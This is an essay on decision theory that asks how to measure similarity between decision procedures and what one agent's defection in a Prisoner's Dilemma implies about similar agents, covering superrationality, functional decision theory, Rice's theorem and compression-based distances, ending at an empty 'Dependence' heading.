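# Measuring similarity between decision procedures, and what one agent's defection says about similar agents

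## The question and the ideas it rests on

A decision procedure is the process by which an agent turns its situation and beliefs into an action. When two agents run nearly the same procedure, one agent's action looks like evidence of what the other will do. Suppose a seller ships goods to agent A, who promises to pay within a week but never does. Agent B then places an order on the same terms. The seller has never dealt with B, but she knows that B decides almost exactly as A does. A and B might be two buyers who learned the job from the same manual, or two copies of a purchasing program with slightly different settings. The seller must decide whether to ship to B.

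Most people would hesitate. It is harder to say how much the seller should hesitate, because that depends on what "almost exactly" means and whether anyone can measure it.

An agent defects when it benefits itself at the other's expense, in a situation where both would do better if both cooperated. A's non-payment is a plain case. An agent bluffs when it announces a threat or promise that its procedure will not carry out. A bluffed if its procedure was never going to pay. If the procedure did order the payment and the bank lost it, A broke its promise without bluffing, and the missed payment is little evidence about B. The seller sees only that the money is missing. Her trust in B is the probability she assigns to B cooperating or keeping its word, and to work out how far to lower it, she needs some idea of how closely B's conduct correlates with A's.

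### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The standard model of such temptations is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the one-shot version the players meet once, so neither can punish the other later. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player G, where G is greater than 1; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A's payoffs are then:

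| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | G − 1 | −1 |
| A defects | G | 0 |

A and B each get exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 0 each, when they could have had G − 1 each by cooperating.

Now suppose B is an exact copy of A, facing the same choice in a separate room. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the payoffs for this twin version in dollars. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above with G = 1,000, measured in thousands of dollars, with $1,000 added to each. If the copies choose alike, the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect. Decision theorists disagree over whether this should affect A's choice.

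A causal decision theorist ranks actions by what they cause. A's choice cannot affect B's, so defecting gets A one unit more whatever B does. A therefore defects, B reasons the same way, and each gets 0. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected this game to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. Lewis observed that the surest way to predict the player's choice is to put a replica of him in a replica of his situation and see what it does. B is such a replica of A. Lewis would still have taken the thousand, and he held that defecting is rational however alike the two prisoners are.

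Evidential decision theorists rank actions by the payoff one would expect on learning that one had taken them. A's choice is conclusive evidence that its copy chooses the same, so A expects G − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and therefore cooperates. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, the same reasoning favours leaving the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem, because taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains a million.

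Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also leads A to cooperate, but for a different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best, given that everything computing the same function will produce the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. Their analogy is a pair of calculators, perhaps of different designs, computing 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though no signal passes between them.

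The reason for a correlation matters because correlation can exist without shared computation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refraining would not prevent cancer. A functional decision theorist smokes because the lesion does not compute her decision. For her, similarity bears on a choice only if it involves shared computation, so correlation alone is not enough.

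This leaves open what to do when a copy is only fairly good. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), thought Lewis's conclusion deplorable and argued that the case for cooperating holds even if the copy often fails to match. His prisoner can win a million minutes of freedom if he and a computer replica both hold out, or a thousand if both confess. Leslie would still hold out if the replica failed to match him 8% of the time, or 35%, or even 49%. The arithmetic supports him if one accepts evidential reasoning: at 49% error, holding out is worth 510,000 minutes on average and confessing 491,000. Lewis would reply that this calculation treats a correlation as an effect. Leslie partly concedes this, calling the relation "quasi-causation", but insists that it is as useful as real causation for getting things done.

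### Hofstadter's letter

Douglas Hofstadter named the idea that similar reasoners should cooperate, and he tried it on his friends. He described the experiment in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He asked twenty friends by letter to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each person's answer would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. A pair of cooperators got $3 each, a pair of defectors got $1 each, and in a mixed pair the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

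Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. He reasoned that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If there is a rational answer, all twenty will reach it, so either all will cooperate or all will defect. Each prefers the $57 they would get if all cooperate to the $19 they would get if all defect. He called reasoners superrational if they assume that the others are rational, that the others assume the same, and so on. The argument is older than the term. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* traces it to papers by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981.

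Fourteen of the twenty defected. The defectors made $43 each, and the six cooperators made $15 each. Hofstadter thought most of the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be named in print as a defector.

The argument makes the strong assumption that there is exactly one rational answer and that all the players will find it. Oesterheld separates this from a weaker assumption with two versions of a simplified game. In both, a player who cooperates adds $2 to everybody else's payoff and one who defects adds $5 to their own, so each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. The organiser tells the players in one version that they are all rational, and in the other only that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Oesterheld thinks similar players should cooperate even without being told they are rational,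 but this depends mostly on whether they are similar enough. The seller in the opening case has to consider the same question, because she knows only that A and B are alike and has no reason to think them ideally rational.

### Two uses of similarity

While the calls were still coming in, Hofstadter had seven answers, five of them D, and wondered whether he could project a final tally of about 14 to 6. He then asked how much he could learn about the others' choices from his own. These are different questions, although the answers to both use the word "similar".

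An outside observer can use similarity to project the tally, inferring from what a few agents have done what others like them will do. Hofstadter compared this to forecasting an election from early returns. Two counties can vote alike year after year without either influencing the other, because similar pressures act on similar voters. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the observer doesn't choose the conduct she uses as evidence, so there is no puzzle about what her choice can influence.

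The agent's use is the contested one. The agent treats its own choice, before making it, as evidence about what similar agents do or, in functional decision theory, as fixing what they do. The relevant quantity is dependence, which is how much the other agent's probability of cooperating rises when one cooperates rather than defects. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends, lost sleep over the letter but still defected, reasoning that nothing he did would affect what anybody else did.

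Another friend, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone's mind worked like his own. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. His forecast was excellent. He then worked out his best reply to a field with six or seven cooperators, and defected. Buresh had used himself as a sample of the others, then chosen as if his choice had no bearing on theirs. Hofstadter thought this was a mistake, but a causal decision theorist would say that both the forecast and the choice were right. The same distinction between predicting and choosing applies to the lesion. A doctor who hears that a stranger smokes should think the lesion more likely, whether or not the correlation should affect the smoker's own choice.

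Oesterheld points out that people usually have other evidence about how those around them behave, so their own choices add less. Similarly, if the seller had a long record of B's dealings, A's default would add little to what she knows about B.

The two uses of similarity can combine when A knows that sellers generalise. Suppose A foresees that if it keeps the goods, the seller will turn B away. If A has a stake in B's business, because they share an owner or an aim, B's lost order is an ordinary bad consequence of defecting, and even a causal decision theorist has to count it. An A that cares only about itself may also have a reason not to defect, though a less straightforward one. Agents like A face similar temptations elsewhere. If their choices are correlated with A's, an A that defects should expect them to defect too, and should expect sellers to hold their defections against it. Only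 an agent that accepts the agent's use of similarity will find this reason persuasive.

### The request for a smooth metric

Oesterheld's larger proposal, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), made the vagueness of "similar enough" a more serious problem. If the universe is vast, it probably contains many agents who reason as people here do but want different things. On the evidential view, if someone takes those agents' values into account, it is more likely that they take hers into account. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma against copies, or close copies, of our own decision algorithm. But an agent with exactly our values already wants what we want, so there is little to gain from trading with it. The gains come from agents with different values, so the proposal needs a correlation between their decisions and ours that holds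 despite that difference.

In August 2018 a researcher who was building a model of superrationality asked online for objections. One commenter replied that the idea would be far more credible if there were a sensible measure of how similar two agents are, and that correlation could not be that measure. Someone who always cooperates is perfectly correlated with a trivial program that always cooperates, yet it seems rational to defect against the program, since it will cooperate regardless. An anonymous participant objected that similarity isn't necessary, because programs that can inspect each other's code, and that cooperate on finding proof that the other will, can cooperate even if they are written quite differently. The commenter answered that those programs share an algorithm at a higher level, and asked again for a way to compare algorithms that are *not* the same. The measure should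 be smooth, so that if two algorithms differ only in some wildly unlikely case, the loss of cooperation is negligible. Nobody seemed to know how to build such a measure. The researcher suggested that any smoothness would have to come from uncertainty about the algorithms, since two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not.

Work on cooperation between similar agents has since become more formal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers machine-learning agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An older way to get agents to cooperate is to let them read each other's source code, and the paper studies similarity as another way.

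Smoothness may be unattainable in some games, whatever the measure. Hofstadter describes one that his friend Bob Wolf invented. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice until a player wonders whether someone else might waver, notices that wondering this is itself a form of wavering, and realises that the others are probably doing the same. If each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, then pushing has the higher expected payoff. Hofstadter called this growing uncertainty "reverberant doubt", and it is worse among quick reasoners who think alike. Among such players, a small doubt can end all cooperation, and their similarity helps it spread.

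### What a measure would have to do

In mathematics, "metric" strictly means a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical things, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A measure suited to the seller's problem would need other properties, and might be unable to satisfy all of these.

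- It should give degrees of similarity between procedures that are not identical, and a tiny difference should cost only a little cooperation or a little trust.
- It should not count bare agreement in action as likeness. The unconditional cooperator and the thoughtful twin may both cooperate today, but only the twin's choice is tied to one's own reasoning.
- Differences of construction that never affect a decision should not count, or two calculators of different make would come out as strangers.
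- It should give weight to the situations at stake. A and B may agree on a thousand routine orders and part ways on the one where cheating pays, and that is the one the seller cares about. This sits awkwardly with smoothness, because a rare case is the very thing a smooth measure is supposed to discount.
- Randomness needs handling. Hofstadter imagines a billion-dollar prize that goes to whichever of twenty people sends a telegram, provided only one does. His superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send only on one particular face. All twenty run the same procedure, and with luck exactly one of them acts differently from the rest.
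- An observer should be able to estimate it from what she can actually see. Hofstadter traced his friends' decisions to pressures with "private or unmeasurable factors" behind them, which is not much help to a seller with an order on her desk.

If we measure similarity by how much we can infer about one agent from another's conduct, the property of a true metric we are most likely to lose is symmetry, which requires the distance from A to B to equal the distance from B to A. Suppose B defects whenever A does, and on many other occasions. If we learn that A defects, we can be certain that B does too, but if we learn only that B defects, we can't be sure about A.

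## When two decision procedures count as the same

A metric is zero only between identical things, so measuring the distance between A's and B's decision procedures first requires deciding when they would count as identical. There are at least four possible criteria: the procedures have the same source code, give the same action in every situation, reach their actions by the same steps, or descend from a common original.

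Suppose A is a purchasing program that reads two numbers, each a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. One is the bill and the other is an estimate of what future dealings with the seller are worth. A pays if future dealings are worth more than the bill, and otherwise keeps both the goods and the money. The seller might meet any of these programs as B:

- The renamed copy is A with the variable "bill" changed to "invoice" throughout.
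- The lookup table compares nothing. It holds a million stored answers, one for each pair of numbers, and every answer matches A's.
- The stranger's program follows A's rule step for step, but its programmer had never heard of A and used another language.
- The altered copy is A with one extra line, which refuses every bill above $900.

| B is the | Same code as A | Same behaviour | Same steps | Common origin |
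|---|---|---|---|---|
| renamed copy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| lookup table | no | yes | no | only if its answers came from A |
| stranger's program | no | yes | yes | no |
| altered copy | no | no | no | yes |

### Same code

Comparing source code is easy, but it is too strict a test. The renamed copy fails it despite paying exactly the same bills as A, and a seller who treated the copy as unrelated to A would ignore everything she had learned about A. Ignoring names would let the copy pass. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, agree that a reasonable renaming should not change an algorithm, but they point out that names can matter. If someone makes each name as long as *War and Peace*, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, will crash. The maximum safe length depends on the compiler.

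Identical code does not guarantee identical behavior either. The C language leaves the order of some calculations to the compiler, so the same program can behave differently on two machines. Two copies of A will also act differently if one has a more optimistic estimate of future dealings. That estimate is an input here, but a programmer could have written it into the code as a fixed setting, and then their code would differ. Comparing procedures therefore requires deciding what belongs to the procedure and what belongs to its situation.

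### Same behaviour, and Rice's theorem

Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. By this standard the renamed copy, the lookup table and the stranger's program are all the same as A. It looks like the right standard for the seller, who loses money when B fails to pay, whatever went on inside B.

It is hard to check whether a program behaves exactly like another program, A. This property depends only on the function the program computes. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't.

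To see why, suppose the seller owned a perfect checker that could report whether any program behaves exactly like A. A buyer could write a program B that begins by running the checker on B's own code. If the checker reports that B behaves like A, B pays no bills. If the checker reports that it doesn't, B follows A's rule, so the report is wrong either way. Kleene's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of* derives Rice's theorem from it. So no general test can determine whether two programs compute the same function.

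Rice's theorem leaves the seller some options, because she doesn't have to deal with arbitrary programs. If B must answer within a second and there are only a million possible inputs, she can try them all. The awkward buyer's trick fails here because the checker would have to run B a million times inside a single run of B, and B would miss its deadline. Equivalence is also decidable for finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If the inputs are unlimited but both programs always answer, the seller can search for a disagreement. She will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends, so it can show that B differs from A but not that they are the same. She can also estimate how often two programs agree, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

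### Same steps

The lookup table matches A's answers without following A's steps. This matters for bills outside the million stored cases. If the limit rises to $2,000, A's rule still gives an answer for the larger bills, but the table has no entries for them. A seller who knows that B follows A's steps can predict what B will do with a bill neither program has been given before, but she can't if she knows only that B has matched A so far.

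*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) makes this standard precise by defining an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record the steps of a computation. Under this definition, two programs that return the truth value they receive can express the same algorithm even if their texts differ. Applying the definition requires first deciding what counts as a step.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how hard it is to say when two procedures are the same. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. From 30 and 12 it reaches 18 and 12, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The other version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 30 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is again 6. The steps differ, and a child who can't yet divide could carry out only the first version.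 Yet mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", and usually mean the division version, although Euclid gave the subtraction one. Blass and colleagues add that on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to program division is as repeated subtraction, so the difference disappears.

"When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" concludes that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Part of the argument is that such a relation would have to be transitive: if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X must be the same as Z. Consider a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. One program asks six questions in turn to reach a result. Another looks up all 63 answers at once and consults an enormous table with an entry for every combination. If the programs keep a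 record of which questions they used, one can reasonably call them different algorithms. Programs in between look up the first *k* answers together and then ask the rest one at a time. With *k* = 1 this is the tree and with *k* = 63 it is the table, and moving from one value of *k* to the next changes only some bookkeeping. If none of these 62 small changes produces a different algorithm, then by transitivity the tree and the table are the same, so anyone who calls them different must say which change made the difference.

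Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program's output is another's input. A programmer can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which is slow but takes very little. On a small device these are different algorithms, but on a large computer with time to spare the difference may not matter. Blass and colleagues think any useful notion of sameness will be tied to some purpose.

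I find the argument from purpose the more helpful of the two for the seller, because she only wants to know whether B will pay, and she can choose a standard that helps her predict that without settling what "algorithm" means in general. The chain of small changes is less of a problem if we measure the distance between algorithms instead of judging them simply the same or different, since 62 small distances can add up to a large one. Blass and colleagues saw no natural metric on programs, but a later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), defines one.

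### Common origin

Sellers rarely see a buyer's code or reasoning. They are more likely to know that two buyers learned from the same manual or that two programs came from the same vendor.

A common origin is neither sufficient for the same behaviour, as the altered copy shows, nor necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The calculators still give the same answers.

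But an agent's origin can be good evidence of how it will choose. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor can do better than chance without running anyone's algorithm. The seller can do the same with buyers who trained from one manual if she knows whether people with that training tend to pay. She doesn't need to establish that they compute the same function.

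### What functional decision theory needs

A functional decision theorist has to be more careful about which procedures count as the same. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that in the scenarios she imagines, all instantiations of her function vary together. So if she misjudges which procedures are instantiations of it, she will misjudge the consequences of her choice.

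The definition of subjunctive dependence, read literally, concerns behaviour rather than steps, since different algorithms can compute the same function. On this reading, the lookup table would count as computing A's function. The theory's defenders have sometimes insisted on it, and one noted that it was a reason to call the theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic".

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks how the agent is supposed to imagine the function giving a different output. If the function outputs "defect" on some input, it does so by mathematical necessity, so imagining that it outputs "cooperate" means supposing something impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose a falsehood and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent who reasoned this way could conclude both that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.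 Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians can reason about conjectures whose truth they don't know. But they concede that they have no satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats this gap as one of the main challenges for functional decision theory.

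Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs for other problems stay fixed when the agent supposes that it gives a different output for this one. If they don't, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because a different act would be advantageous in a different problem.

Schwarz also worries about how many agents the supposition covers. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children is sure they would make his life miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children. One commenter replied that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, because the argument gives the father no matching reason to have children, and that any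 difference between the two choices breaks the link between them. Schwarz answered that the man only has *reason to believe* that the choices were the same. The dispute is over whether father and son are giving the same input to the same function, or only share a decision theory.

That distinction also limits a simpler defence. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* argues that twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma are clones, so they have the same decision theory and reach the same conclusion. This works for perfect clones in matching situations, who are the same by all four standards. For anyone else, sharing a decision theory isn't enough, because two followers of the same theory can act differently if they believe or want different things.

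### MacAskill's calculators

More fundamentally, MacAskill objects that no fact settles whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their outputs.

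If he is right, whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran the player's algorithm also depends on interpretation, and functional decision theory gives no definite advice. He also doesn't expect a general theory of physical computation to help. Under most such theories, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping links its physical states to the algorithm's states, and usually many such mappings exist. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them, and then the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

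One defender replied in a comment that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns either one's outputs into the other's. Likewise, a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" still predicts that the player will take two boxes. Another defender held that the foreign calculator must work out the ordinary sum before it adds the sign, so both machines depend on the function for ordinary addition. A reader asked why one couldn't equally say that the ordinary calculator works out the foreign answer and then removes the sign. Someone replied that the direction doesn't matter, because each output determines the other.

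I think these replies deal with the minus sign but not with the economy. Anyone who knows the translation in advance can use one calculator to predict the other. An observer can ignore a mapping that someone could construct only after seeing what both systems did, because it would be useless for prediction. Being able to predict is enough for the seller, who cares whether the money arrives, not whether B's computer signals "pay" with a 1 or a 0. She could even learn from a program that always does the opposite of A, though nobody would call it a copy. But a functional decision theorist who wants an objective fact about which systems share her function still has to say which translations are allowed.

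Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, conceded that this is a big challenge. He argued that other views need such a fact too. If suffering depends on what a brain computes, for instance, there must be a fact about what it computes. He also suggested that the consequences of a different output might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence from July 2026, declines to define when two algorithms are the same and proposes to "retreat and declare victory" with a version of the theory that avoids the question.

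MacAskill has a related complaint about sharp boundaries. He considers a series of Newcomb problems that starts with a brain lesion determining the contents of the box, and the mechanism becomes slightly more like a reasoning predictor each time. At some point functional decision theory switches from taking both boxes to taking one, although the physical change is tiny. Commenters answered that ordinary choices switch suddenly too, as when one hotel's price creeps upward until a traveller books the other. But the traveller switches when the two hotels are almost equally good, so it matters little exactly where the switch comes. If sameness is all or nothing, the value of taking one box jumps by nearly a million dollars at the boundary. An agent can smooth out the jump by assigning a probability to the predictor's computing her function, but then she needs a way to estimate that probability.

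### The AlienDT case

A participant in an online discussion of functional decision theory described a case that isolates the difficulty. You are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who follows "AlienDT". You know only that AlienDT is a completely different algorithm from yours and that it has a high probability, say 0.9, of giving the same output as yours in this problem. The participant thought you should obviously cooperate, but couldn't see how functional decision theory could reach that answer.

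AlienDT has different code and different steps by stipulation, and nothing suggests a common origin. A functional decision theorist who requires shared code, shared steps or a common origin should therefore defect, treating the match as mere correlation. If she requires only the same behaviour, the answer is less clear. A 10% chance of a mismatch means she can't be sure the two procedures compute the same function. But a wholly different algorithm can compute the same function, so she can treat 0.9 as her probability that they do, which makes cooperation clearly better.

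The evidential calculation assumes that the alien matches you with probability 0.9 whether you cooperate or defect. On that assumption, with the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use for twins, cooperating is worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. But if you cooperate 90% of the time, an alien that always cooperates also matches you with probability 0.9. Your dependence is 0.8 in the first case and zero in the second, so you can't decide what to do from the 0.9 figure alone.

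Replies in the discussion partly filled this gap. One defender said that if the alien merely agrees with you on a large fraction of all possible inputs, this tells you almost nothing about the present one, but that you should cooperate if you learn that the agreement is concentrated on situations like yours. Another imagined that the players, Alice and the alien Bob, swap source code. If Alice can verify that Bob, given her code, will do whatever she does, she should cooperate however strange his algorithm is. Rice's theorem rules out a method that would verify this for every possible Bob, but Alice needs to verify it only for this one. The participant who had raised the case wasn't satisfied and asked what kind of dependence this was supposed to be, since the two algorithms merely happened to be correlated.

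The seller can use the alien's record without answering that question. If B has defaulted in 90% of the cases where A defaulted, A's latest default is a strong reason not to ship to B, even if B is an alien. But she lacks a reason to expect the pattern to continue when the order is larger or the terms are new. Shared steps would give her one, and a common origin would too, though less reliably.

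## Ways to measure the distance between procedures

The simplest way to compare two procedures is to measure how often they act differently. Let f(x) and g(x) be the actions that procedures f and g take in situation x. Their average disagreement is the probability that f(x) differs from g(x) for a situation x drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Their agreement rate is 1 minus this probability.

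### Average disagreement

The purchasing program A pays when future dealings are worth more than the bill. The altered copy does the same but refuses every bill above $900. The programs act differently only when the bill is above $900 and the future value exceeds the bill. There are 99 such future values for a bill of $901, 98 for a bill of $902, and so on down to none at $1,000, for a total of 4,950 out of a million possible pairs of bill and future value. If every pair is equally likely, the programs agree 99.5% of the time.

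That is little comfort to a seller who has a $950 order and knows that the buyer expects future dealings worth $980. A would pay and the altered copy wouldn't, so they disagree on 100% of orders like this one. The two calculations use the same programs but weight the situations differently.

The average disagreement depends on the distribution, so the main difficulty is choosing one. Weighting each pair by the size of the bill only raises the disagreement from 0.5% to 0.9%, because A itself seldom pays large bills. The seller does better to condition on what she knows about the order in front of her. This also eases the conflict between wanting a smooth measure and caring about rare cases. A difference in a very unlikely situation should add almost nothing to the distance until that situation becomes likely, as it does once the $950 order has arrived.

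She can estimate average disagreement from records. If A and B acted alike on 300 comparable past orders, she can be about 95% confident that they disagree less than 1% of the time, provided those orders were independent draws from the distribution she cares about. If all 300 were under $500, she has learned nothing about bills above $900, and a buyer who plans to cheat can first build a long record of small payments. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) faces the same difficulty because it computes similarity scores for language models from benchmarks, and some benchmarks have more to do with cooperation than others.

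Average disagreement is never negative and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because wherever f and h act differently, g must act differently from at least one of them. The disagreement between f and h therefore can't exceed the disagreement between f and g plus the disagreement between g and h. But average disagreement can be zero between procedures that aren't identical, such as A and the lookup table, or two programs that differ only in situations with zero probability. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. This is hardly a problem for the seller, who doesn't want to count differences that never affect a payment.

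Counting disagreements works poorly for programs that act randomly. Two copies of a program that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay will disagree half the time if they toss separate coins, so the program is at distance 0.5 from its own copy. The usual remedy is to compare the probabilities of each action instead of the actions themselves. If f pays a certain bill with probability 0.9 and g pays it with probability 0.7, they are 0.2 apart in that situation, and the distance between them is the average of these gaps over all situations. The two coin-tossers are then at distance zero, but the measure no longer distinguishes programs that toss the same coin from programs that toss separate ones.

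### Worst-case disagreement

An average is a poor guide if B decides which orders to place, because B can pick the situation in which it differs from A. A cautious seller might instead use the largest difference between A and B in any situation. For programs that never randomise, this distance is 0 if they agree everywhere and 1 if they differ anywhere. It is a metric on patterns of behaviour, but it is nearly useless because the altered copy is as far from A as a program that never pays anyone.

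For programs that toss coins, a worst-case distance can take intermediate values. *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (Crubillé and Dal Lago, 2017) studies a distance of this kind. It places each of two programs inside the same larger program, called a context, and compares the probabilities that the whole eventually finishes running. The distance between the two programs is the largest gap in this probability that any context can produce. It is a pseudometric with values from 0 to 1.

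Suppose one program always finishes and another fails to finish one time in a thousand. A context that runs the program once produces a gap of 0.001 in the probability of finishing. If contexts can also copy the program, one can run many copies and finish only if all of them do. With ten thousand copies, that context always finishes when given the first program, but finishes only about once in 22,000 tries when given the second. Adding more copies brings the gap arbitrarily close to 1, so the distance between the programs is 1, the maximum.

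Copying doesn't amplify every difference. Crubillé and Dal Lago show that a program that never finishes stays at distance 1/2 from one that finishes half the time. Requiring more copies to finish only makes the second program look more like the first. But if the language also lets a context run copies in parallel and finish as soon as any one of them does, contexts can amplify any difference, however small, to the maximum.

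The seller can see the same effect in her accounts. Suppose one buyer pays 90% of the time and another 80%, independently on each order. Their chances of paying a single bill differ by 10 percentage points, but their chances of paying six in a row are 53% and 26%, a difference of 27 points. So even if she knows both rates exactly, how different the buyers are to her depends on how many payments in a row her business needs.

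### Distance between descriptions

Someone who can read the code might compare the programs' texts instead of their conduct. The most general method rests on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as an input. If x and y have a lot in common, having y makes x much easier to produce. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, use this idea to define the normalised information distance, which in slightly simplified form is

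max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The division corrects for length. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.8 million base pairs in its genome, and its close relative *H. influenzae* has about 1.9 million. Without the division, *H. influenzae* would be measured as closer to an unrelated bacterium with an equally short genome than to *E. coli*.

This distance runs from 0 to 1 and meets the requirements for a metric, up to an error that shrinks as the texts become more complex. Li and colleagues prove that it is also universal, meaning that if any distance from a very wide class is small for two texts, this one is at least as small, again up to a small error. The class includes every computable distance that they count as properly normalised, so the measure in effect reflects whatever regularity two texts share.

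The normalised information distance is uncomputable. Kolmogorov complexity is too, but it can be approximated from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. The normalised distance can't be approximated even in this way. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi, 2009) proves that, for texts of n bits, no method whose estimates only fall can always get within (log n)/n of the true value, and no method whose estimates only rise can always get within 1/2. Answering 1/2 every time would do about as well, since the distance runs from 0 to 1.

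The construction in the proof of the second result shows what goes wrong. It starts with a random-looking text x and a string *a* that a very short program can print, but only after an enormously long time. Flipping every bit of x where *a* has a 1 produces a second text, y. A short program can turn x into y by first computing *a*, so the distance between them is almost zero, but x and y look unrelated to anyone who doesn't have time to finish that computation.

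In practice, people replace K with a file's size after ordinary compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is one file followed by the other, the compression distance is (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}. If y repeats much of x, the compressor needs little extra space for it. Li and colleagues used this distance to build a family tree of mammals from mitochondrial DNA and a tree of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they mention an earlier use to detect plagiarism in student programs. But compressors miss some regularities that a short program could exploit. For example, a short program can generate the first 10²³ binary digits of π, but no standard compressor can find the pattern in them. The method has also done badly on proteins, where *Compression ratios based on the Universal Similarity Metric still yield protein distances*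 found its results far from those of CATH, an established classification.

Even with a perfect compressor, the seller could not rely on the distance between two programs' texts to predict how differently they behave. Changing the "greater than" sign in A's rule to "less than" alters one character, but the new program pays every bill A refuses and refuses every bill A pays, except in the 0.1% of cases where the two numbers are equal. Adding a million random, unused characters to A leaves its behavior unchanged but puts the padded version at a distance of nearly 1 from the original.

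The seller can still learn from a program that does the opposite of A, so the reversed-sign case is not a complete failure. This kind of closeness is a reason to expect good predictions, though they may be predictions of default.

Li and colleagues make their distance symmetric by taking the larger of K(x | y) and K(y | x). When they tried the one-way quantity on genomes, it put a marsupial in the wrong part of the tree. A symmetric measure suits ancestry, which has no preferred direction, but the seller's problem has one because she wants to infer B's conduct from A's.

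### Dependence

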